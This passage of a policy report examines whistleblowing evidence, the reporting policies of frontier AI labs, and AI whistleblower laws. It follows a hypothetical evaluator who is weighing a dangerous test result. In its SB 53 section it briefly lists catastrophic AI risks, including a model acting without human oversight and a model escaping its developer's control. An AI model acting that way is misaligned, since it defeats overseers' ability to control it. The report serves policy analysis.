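Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the developers who read the ACM code also had it in front of them when they made their choices. An oath may work better because it is a promise about the specific thing a person is about to do, whereas the ACM code covers almost everything a computing professional might do. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two directly.

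These experiments also mostly involve people who can be honest without asking anyone's permission. The evaluator with Monday's test result has told her manager the truth. Her difficulty is that her manager disagrees with her about what to do next, not that she is tempted to cheat.

### Who exposed corporate fraud?

Research on whole companies comes closer to her situation because it includes people who contradicted their employers. But the researchers could not run randomized experiments on corporate fraud, so they worked backwards from cases that came to light.

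*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) draws its cases from lawsuits that shareholders brought against US companies between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue so routinely when a share price falls sharply on bad news that a large fraud was unlikely to emerge without a lawsuit. The study includes only companies with more than $750 million in assets and excludes suits that looked frivolous, including those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which leaves 216 cases. The frauds in these cases are only alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

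The researchers searched about 800 news articles for each case to find who first brought the fraud to light. Often it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

Of the 152 cases that a company's own management or board had not revealed, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and the media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, exposed 10.5 percent, and the SEC 7 percent.

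The study counts successful exposures, not how many people had the chance to make one, so it doesn't show that an individual employee is more likely to speak up than an auditor. A large company has thousands of employees and usually one audit firm, so thousands of people may have known something and said nothing.

Auditors may also have stopped frauds that never reached the sample. The low number of Section 10A reports leaves the same uncertainty. Dyck and colleagues say their data can't show how much fraud any of these groups deterred.

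"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that the share of corporate frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and links the rise to a tougher auditing standard approved in October 2002. The standard may well have helped, but auditors had other new reasons to be careful, since Arthur Andersen had just collapsed and Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The paper found no sign that the Act's new protection for employees made a difference.

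Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client around the time the fraud came out, compared with 14 to 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds someone else exposed. Some of the auditors who exposed fraud may have resigned by choice, but the figure isn't encouraging for an auditor deciding whether to speak.

Employees who exposed cases fared badly too. In 45 percent of those cases, they did not give their names. Of those who did, 82 percent alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many said some version of "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

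Financial rewards seem to have persuaded some employees to report fraud. In the cases Dyck and colleagues (2010) studied, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, and a federal law lets someone who exposes a fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between industries, but some differences are hard to measure. Nurses and doctors, for example, have professional duties to report, which may have contributed to the gap. Dyck and colleagues still argued for extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, partly because they saw little evidence that rewards had led to many frivolous claims.

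### Do internal reports prevent lawsuits?

Most employees who raise a concern do so only inside the company, by telling a manager or using its hotline, and outsiders normally can't see what happens next. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained records of nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies.

The records came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies counted as more active users if more employees submitted reports, the reports contained more information and managers followed up more often. The researchers then looked at what happened to the companies in court.

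An increase of one standard deviation in the use of reporting channels, roughly the step from an average company to one more active than five in six others, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years. These figures come from a NAVEX Global (2018) article on an earlier version of the research, and NAVEX has a commercial interest in them.

Managers might expect more complaints to mean more trouble. According to the same article, executives at many companies aimed to receive no reports at all, which they could easily achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compares such a company to a family whose parents may think all is well because their teenager doesn't mention problems at dinner.

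I find the comparison persuasive as a warning against assuming that a company with few reports has few problems, but it doesn't establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with busy reporting systems were also older and more profitable. They may have had competent managers who encouraged complaints and also gave people fewer reasons to sue. To find out whether the reporting system itself helped, a researcher would need something that changed its use and nothing else about the company, such as a trial that introduced the same hotline in randomly chosen offices first.

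Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company could avoid them by fixing a problem or by persuading an angry employee to settle quietly. The reports typically concern matters such as theft, harassment or manipulated accounts, which managers know how to recognize as violations. Managers who received a report that a model might be too dangerous to release would have to make a difficult technical judgment and perhaps postpone their most important product.

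### Thirty people who did report

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) aimed to advise governments on how to attract reports about AI companies. They knew of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, and it was mainly theoretical.

They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support organisation. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020, so all predate today's safety frameworks. For each case, Beri spent roughly 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reporting process.

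The public record lacks some basic facts even about famous whistleblowers, so where the sources didn't settle a question, he recorded the answer as unclear and gave a range. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share lies between 50 and 67 percent.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers Beri studied seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive, although legal rewards were rarely available. Because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled, Beri compared several accounts of each case and looked at the incentives of colleagues who stayed silent.

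Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but by their final report at least 83 percent had gone outside. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent. It helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a California utility and became a well-known campaigner.

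The movement from internal to external channels fits the evaluator's likely path. If her manager and then the board dismiss her concern, she has to decide whether to take it elsewhere. But the numbers don't measure how often a first report succeeds, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to approach a newspaper and won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

### What a sample of whistleblowers leaves out

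Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only people who reported successfully. This is selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome to be explained, and it makes some conclusions that readers might naturally draw unreliable.

Interviewing only people who reported wrongdoing cannot show whether moral concern makes people more likely to report it. Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, 800 of them are morally troubled by it, and 1 percent of both the troubled and the untroubled report it. Eight of the ten who report will be morally troubled. A researcher who interviews those ten will find that 80 percent had moral motives, even though moral concern had no influence on who reported. To detect an influence, she would also need to interview the 990 who said nothing.

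I doubt that moral concern makes no difference. Another study that Beri and Baker cite, of people who reported fraud by drug companies, also found that integrity mattered to them. But even if nearly all whistleblowers are principled, many principled people may still stay silent, so a lab that hires conscientious evaluators can't assume they will speak up.

Fear deterred at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample to some extent, but all of them still blew the whistle. The sample excludes people who stayed silent out of fear, so fear could have a much larger effect on employees in general.

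The retaliation figures could be wrong in either direction. They leave out reports that managers welcomed, because those produced no story, and this makes retaliation look more common than it is. They also leave out employees who gave up after their bosses punished them for a first complaint, which has the opposite effect. The 82 percent in the study of corporate fraud has similar weaknesses, since it describes employees who gave their names in large public scandals. These figures therefore don't establish that the evaluator has an 82 percent chance of losing her job, or a 57 percent chance of any reprisal.

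Surveys can cover some of the people these studies miss. The survey of American physicians, for instance, included doctors who had kept quiet about an incompetent colleague, so its data could be used to estimate how common silence was.

### What researchers haven't measured at AI labs

Reminding people of a promise, or asking them to make one, can make them more honest about a decision they are about to take. This is one of the smallest effects considered here, but it has the strongest evidence. Randomised experiments support it, though some oaths had no effect and the decisions involved car loans and small payments.

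| Claim | What supports it | What a lab would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A well-timed promise makes people more honest | Randomised experiments | Whether evaluators who sign a promise to be complete include more bad results |
| Reading a code changes decisions | No effect in the experiment on developers; mixed results elsewhere | Whether staff who have studied the lab's safety framework object more often |
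| Enforcement improves conduct | One experiment, in which it helped only conscientious people; otherwise mostly correlations | What happens after someone breaks the framework, and whether colleagues hear about it |
| Busy reporting channels prevent trouble | A correlation with fewer lawsuits | How many concerns staff raise, and how many change a release |
| Whistleblowers suffer for it | Common in known cases; the overall rate is unknown | What happens to everyone who raises a concern, including those who do so quietly |

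None of the studies in the table followed staff at an AI lab. Labs could collect much of this information, for example by asking evaluators in an anonymous survey whether they had ever kept a safety concern to themselves. A lab could also run the experiment in the first row by asking a random half of its evaluators to sign a short promise before they write up their results.

The effect on releases would be much harder to measure. A lab makes only a few major deployment decisions a year, and each involves a different model, different tests and different commercial pressure. If a lab introduced a duty to refuse in January and delayed a model in March, nobody could be confident that the duty had caused the delay. Researchers would learn more from the many smaller decisions before a release, such as whether to keep an alarming result in the summary for the chief executive.

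## What do AI labs' own policies let staff report or refuse?

Some labs have written rules for staff who object to one of these smaller decisions. At OpenAI, an evaluator whose alarming test result is left out of a summary can use the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

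### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. Investigators then collect documents and interview people to try to establish whether somebody broke a rule. They normally update the person who made the report within 30 days. If the allegations are serious, the company may notify the board's audit committee.

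An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy's examples include weak safeguards and dangers from new capabilities, so the evaluator's concern about Monday's test result qualifies. She can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets her stay anonymous while the team asks her questions.

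But she won't get a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts review whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. They can pass her concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee "as appropriate". They can also take no further action if they conclude that the right people have already made a business decision.

Such a review might have helped before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision didn't know that engineers had objected. It would have helped less at Bristol, where the hospital's chief executive had received the anaesthetist's warning years earlier. Similarly, there is nothing for the review to correct if OpenAI's chief executive has already read the evaluator's full results and accepted the risk.

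OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The American engineers' code, by contrast, requires an engineer to notify others when somebody overrules her on a danger to life, however good the debate was. OpenAI's approach makes sense for most research disputes, since a lab couldn't function if everyone who lost an argument started a formal complaint. But it is much less reassuring when the dispute is about a model that might help to kill thousands of people.

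The evaluator also has only until Thursday. The policy's two-day and 30-day targets are in its section on misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell her when it has finished its review, and nothing in the policy delays a release until then.

An employee who reports that somebody intentionally broke OpenAI's safety framework could get a full investigation, because the policy counts intentional violations of AI safety rules as misconduct. An accidental breach seems to count only as a safety concern. Compliance staff may therefore have to guess what a colleague intended before anyone has investigated.

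### Permission to report, and a narrow right to refuse

OpenAI "expects" staff to report conduct that might violate its policies, but only "asks" them to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion hasn't resolved. Managers have a firmer duty to pass concerns on promptly. OpenAI can dismiss people who retaliate, but its policy sets no penalty for staying silent, so an employee who shares a colleague's safety concerns and says nothing faces no sanction comparable to a doctor losing their licence.

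OpenAI's policy gives staff the right to report to an outside authority, and they are "always free" to do so without telling the company first. The policy names California's attorney general as one possible recipient of reports about potentially catastrophic safety problems. But OpenAI treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

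The policy also forbids retaliation against anyone for "refusing to participate in misconduct". This gives staff a right, but not a duty, to refuse some work. The evaluator could rely on it if her manager told her to skip a test that the safety framework requires. It wouldn't protect her if she refused to help release a model that had passed every required step, however dangerous she thought it was. Engineers face a similar gap when a design meets every standard but still seems deadly, though their employers don't write those standards, whereas AI labs write their own safety frameworks.

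### What the other labs have disclosed

In December 2025, Anthropic published the part of its whistleblowing rules that covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

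The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies and sends them a questionnaire. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This seems useful because an evaluator with an ambiguous result may be willing to ask a question long before she is willing to accuse anyone. Anthropic also has a broader policy on violations of law, company policies and its own standards, but keeps it internal.

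Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has not published a separate whistleblowing policy. Its code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation. In 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute that its internal rules also cover misleading statements about AI capabilities, and that its investigators can examine senior managers' conduct without management's approval.

Meta also keeps its policy private but summarizes it in its code of conduct. It is developing a process for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Including the Chief AI Officer is a concern because someone in that role may want the release that the report is about.

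xAI has disclosed the least. Publicly, it says staff can tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", as the Future of Life Institute notes. An evaluator who expects criminals to need six months to exploit a model might struggle to call the threat imminent. In its 2025 survey response xAI said that its policy covers violations of law, but it did not select the option for breaches of its own safety framework.

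Most of the details below on Google, Meta and xAI, and some on Anthropic, come from survey answers and the institute's scoring of them. The details on OpenAI come from its published policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Whole policy | Policy on breaches of the safety framework | Code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Short statement |
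| Who is covered | Staff, interns and contractors; more groups in the EU | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Unclear |
| Which concerns count | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Framework breaches; legal and policy breaches under the internal policy | Legal and framework breaches, other safety concerns | Legal and framework breaches, other safety concerns | Legal breaches |
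| Who investigates | Compliance and other internal teams | Internal investigators | Internal investigators | Compliance and legal staff; AI process still in development | Compliance or legal staff |
| Does the board hear? | When staff think it appropriate | No separate channel for complaints about executives | Separate channel for complaints about executives | Not mentioned in the planned AI process | Unclear |
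| Outside reporting | Any authority | Authorities | Authorities and, in some cases, the media | Authorities | Regulators |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation; anonymous line | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel | Ban on retaliation; anonymous reporting | Ban on retaliation; anonymous reporting | General ban on retaliation; anonymous reporting |
| Right or obligation | Expected for misconduct, requested for safety concerns | Right | Right | Right | Right |
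| Refusing work | Protected if the work is misconduct | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Outcomes published | No | No | No | No | No |

### How an unpublished policy can get the top score

The institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria based mainly on international guidelines and the European Union's whistleblowing law. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels and who can use them, protection from retaliation, investigations, checks on whether the system works, and provisions specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. None of the criteria concerns a right to refuse work.

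| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google came first in 2025 without publishing its policy, because the institute counts survey answers as well as public documents. A company gets zero only where the institute has no information or finds that the policy falls short. Google scored 2 for how easily people could find its policy, but that is only one of 29 criteria. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's transparency about the policy as an improvement, Fortune (2025) reported. Answering a questionnaire is more transparent than ignoring it, but the answers are of little use to an employee in a dispute with Google.

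Survey answers can also make a policy look better than it is. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a score of 10 for protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail. The score fell to 0 in 2026, after Anthropic had published its policy, though the published policy may be narrower than the rules Anthropic had described. OpenAI chose the survey option for full protection of disclosures to outside parties, a category that could include journalists under the question's wording, but its added note mentioned only government agencies. Google scored 10 on the media criterion in both years, but outsiders can't check that score against a full policy.

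Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 partly because it answered the survey. Fortune described it as the only one of five American companies not to answer in 2025. In 2026 Meta received full marks for protecting reports about breaches of its safety framework, although it was still developing the process for them. It scored zero on whether it exempts safety reports from non-disparagement clauses.

Google's score rose by 0.7 even though the company told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year. The institute must have judged the same information more generously, and it may have done the same for other companies. The institute also gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it, and 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although the published policy doesn't describe one. Correcting both marks would leave OpenAI's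 average unchanged, but these errors are a good reason to ignore small differences among the top three.

In both editions, every company scored zero for tracking how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by counting reports, retaliation and appeals. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so large companies can meet this standard.

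### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how the policies work in practice. Legal scholars, whistleblower organisations and AI safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, support its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*. Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its policy at the time.

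AIWI mainly argues that employees often see dangers first and usually try to deal with them internally. Three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation. If internal channels don't work, a company may lose its best chance to fix a problem early. Published policies would let outsiders find weaknesses and let job applicants compare companies.

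Publication could also help people who already work at a lab. One insider told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. An evaluator who asks HR how to report a safety problem reveals that she might have one, but she could read a public web page without alerting anyone. AIWI also says that every insider it has spoken to supports publication, but people who talk to a whistleblower organisation are unlikely to be typical employees.

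The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. In its survey, the institute asks those with private policies why they haven't published them. In 2025 xAI gave no reason, and Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, which it did. Google counted its policy as public because its code of conduct is public. In 2026 Meta replied that its staff could read the policy and the public could read a summary. None of the four companies argued that publishing its policy would do harm.

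AIWI says that these policies contain no trade secrets. OpenAI's policy supports this, since all of its procedures could appear in any large company's handbook. Publishing the policies is worthwhile even if, as a company might reasonably object, their text matters less than how managers treat the people who use them. That objection is a good reason to publish outcomes too.

It is harder to tell whether publication improves a policy. OpenAI published the first version of its policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over non-disparagement agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of this was public relations. That version was three pages long, and its entry on AI safety covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies (OpenAI, 2024). The 2026 version is 13 pages long and accepts concerns that involve no violation.

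AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the company's old Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. OpenAI says it began the revision before it received the critique, so AIWI may deserve little of the credit. Still, outsiders could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had made both public.

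The new policy leaves several of AIWI's criticisms unaddressed. It has no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and no explanation of how independent Compliance is from executives.

AIWI advises insiders to see their own lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. The advice is sensible because a company's lawyers represent the company. AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

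### When the company can change the rule

A lab that writes its own reporting policy also decides what counts as a valid complaint. When Anthropic's tests ran three days late in 2024, an evaluator could have reported a breach. After the company extended the deadline from three months to six, a four-month gap would no longer have been a breach that an evaluator could report.

AI changes quickly, so labs need to revise their rules, but outsiders often can't tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat from earlier commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

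Loose wording in a lab's framework can also leave staff with few breaches to report. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a framework commits a lab only to consider a pause, an evaluator can't report a breach when managers consider one briefly and then continue.

The 2026 index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had put anything durable in their place. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company that loosens the relevant rule first may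 face no penalty.

OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns lets the evaluator report a danger even if the framework permits it. But company staff still judge the concern, and the chief executive still decides on the release. An auditor is in a stronger position because Section 10A ensures that the SEC learns of an illegal act even if the client's board ignores the audit firm's report.

The promise not to retaliate has a similar weakness. AIWI warns that an internal policy may create no legally enforceable rights, especially if the employment contract lets the company dismiss staff at will. An evaluator who relied on the policy and lost her job might then be unable to enforce it.

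OpenAI's directors do face one limit that the company didn't choose. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its restructuring, they secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. If the evaluator's concern reached the board's safety committee, its members would have to disregard what a delay would cost investors. But under the Raising Concerns Policy, Compliance staff and the experts they consult decide whether the committee hears about the concern.

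## Which reports by lab staff does the law protect?

OpenAI's Compliance staff decide whether a safety concern reaches the board, but California law now limits their discretion. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. It also protects some employees who report a concern to the government.

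### Who can report what in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its rules apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. METR's guide for lab staff treats OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as covered. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to meet the computing threshold. Employees of a lab that keeps its computing figures private may therefore be unsure whether the law applies.

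Any employee can report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. A large developer breaches SB 53 if it skips a test that its own safety framework requires. Publishing a materially misleading account of a model's catastrophic risks is also a breach. If the lab leaves Monday's test result out of its published risk summary, the evaluator or any colleague who knows about it may well have a breach to report.

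Only a "covered employee" has specific protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone in information security or only a few specialists, and that a court may have to decide.

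The danger itself must be large. It has to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
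- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee doesn't have to prove any of this, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial".

The evaluator's report qualifies if she fears that the model could launch attacks on its own. It may not qualify if she is more worried about criminals using the model to attack hospitals, because LawAI reads the law as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. She could argue that a criminal who types one instruction and walks away isn't overseeing the attack, but she would probably be making that argument after losing her job.

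The evaluator can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. So even if the evaluator calls the state's hotline and keeps her job, the lab may still release the model.

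### The internal channel and the remedies

A covered employee can use a large developer's anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that she has found a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. This partly fixes a weakness in OpenAI's policy, although a quarterly update could reach the board long after a model's release.

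SB 53 sets a stricter test for protection against retaliation than for using the reporting channel. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause can use the channel, but if her name gets out, she may have no claim under SB 53. LawAI also warns that a company could often guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

If a lab fires an employee who made a report, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief after considering whether the firing would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and the order stays in force while the lab appeals. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees.

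The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty would hardly affect a large lab, so the threat of the employee's lawsuit matters more.

### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. When the Public Press asked who had been involved, a spokesperson for Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the office could not answer.

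Dropping contractors from the protections leaves a serious gap, because labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A panel convened by California's governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already cover contractors.

The same article's claim that SB 53 protects most reports only after somebody has been hurt seems to be a misreading. The law's list of incidents involving injury or damage helps define which employees it covers, while a separate clause sets out what they can report, including dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone. But Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, makes a fair complaint when she compares the threshold to needing "a crystal ball". An employee may be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it would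 kill 20 people or 200.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended narrower coverage. He argued that if too many people qualified, more would use the protections unfairly, and he took seriously the labs' worries about trade secrets. LawAI adds that people who assess these risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports. A state office with little AI expertise might struggle with hundreds of vague warnings.

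These arguments might justify leaving out the sales team, but they are much weaker for a contractor who tests the model. SB 53 protects reports to the government and inside the company, not to the public, which also weakens the concern about trade secrets.

### Dangers that break no rule

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. This works well for embezzlement, which has long been illegal, but AI models can acquire dangerous abilities before anyone has written a rule about them. According to LawAI, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary protections were "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity".

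New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows that whether an evaluator is reporting an illegal act can depend on how the law is drafted. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an evaluator who objected to such a release would have been reporting an illegal act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the ban before it took effect. Once the amended Act takes effect in January 2027, a developer could release a model that creates the same risk without breaking the Act, if it published the required documents and followed its own framework.

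The amendments also deleted the Act's own whistleblower section. This matters less than it might because New York already has a broad general whistleblower law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. They can report anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it is legal and threatens far fewer than 50 people.

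Before going to a public body, a New York employee must normally tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The evaluator has told her manager, who thinks the safeguards are good enough, so she could probably go to a public body now.

### Europe, Britain and the bill in Congress

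According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), staff whose contracts fall under EU law have been able to use the EU Whistleblowing Directive since August 2026 when they report breaches of the AI Act. The directive mainly concerns breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless release could itself be a breach.

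An evaluator in San Francisco could contact the European AI Office through its online whistleblower tool, but the directive generally wouldn't protect her because of her California contract. Labs that signed the EU's code of practice, which Meta has not, have also promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, protects workers who report dangers as well as illegal acts. A worker must reasonably believe that her information shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety and that reporting it is in the public interest. The Act doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff have this protection.

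The United States has no equivalent federal law for private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

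The bill's supporters still see gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom labs contract to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. However, Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as covering independent contractors.

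As of early December 2026, the Act was still a proposal. The Senate had sent it to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and it was still there in June. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the best chance of a vote on these protections. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

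The table compares the laws already in force.

| | Dangers that break no law | Contractors | Going to the press | Refusing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees only, above the catastrophic threshold | Generally not covered | Not protected | Protected if the work would break the law |
| New York | Protected | Many covered | Not protected | Protected if the work is illegal or dangerous |
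| European Union | Protected mainly if the danger also breaches a relevant law | Covered | Protected in limited circumstances | No right in the directive |
| United Kingdom | Protected | Many covered | Protected under strict conditions | May be protected in serious and imminent danger |

### Why the recipient matters

Neither California's nor New York's whistleblower law lists private organisations as recipients of reports. The evaluator might reasonably trust a journalist or a private safety organisation more than a state office. METR, for example, knows far more about testing models than most government lawyers do. But METR isn't a public authority, and she could breach her contract by sending it confidential results without the lab's permission.

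Legislators have some good reasons for preferring that staff report to regulators. A regulator can keep a report secret, demand the company's documents and check whether the employee is right. Nobody can take back a newspaper article, which might reveal trade secrets or, in this case, help criminals attack hardened software. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes balancing useful disclosures against legitimate secrets as one of the main difficulties in writing these laws.

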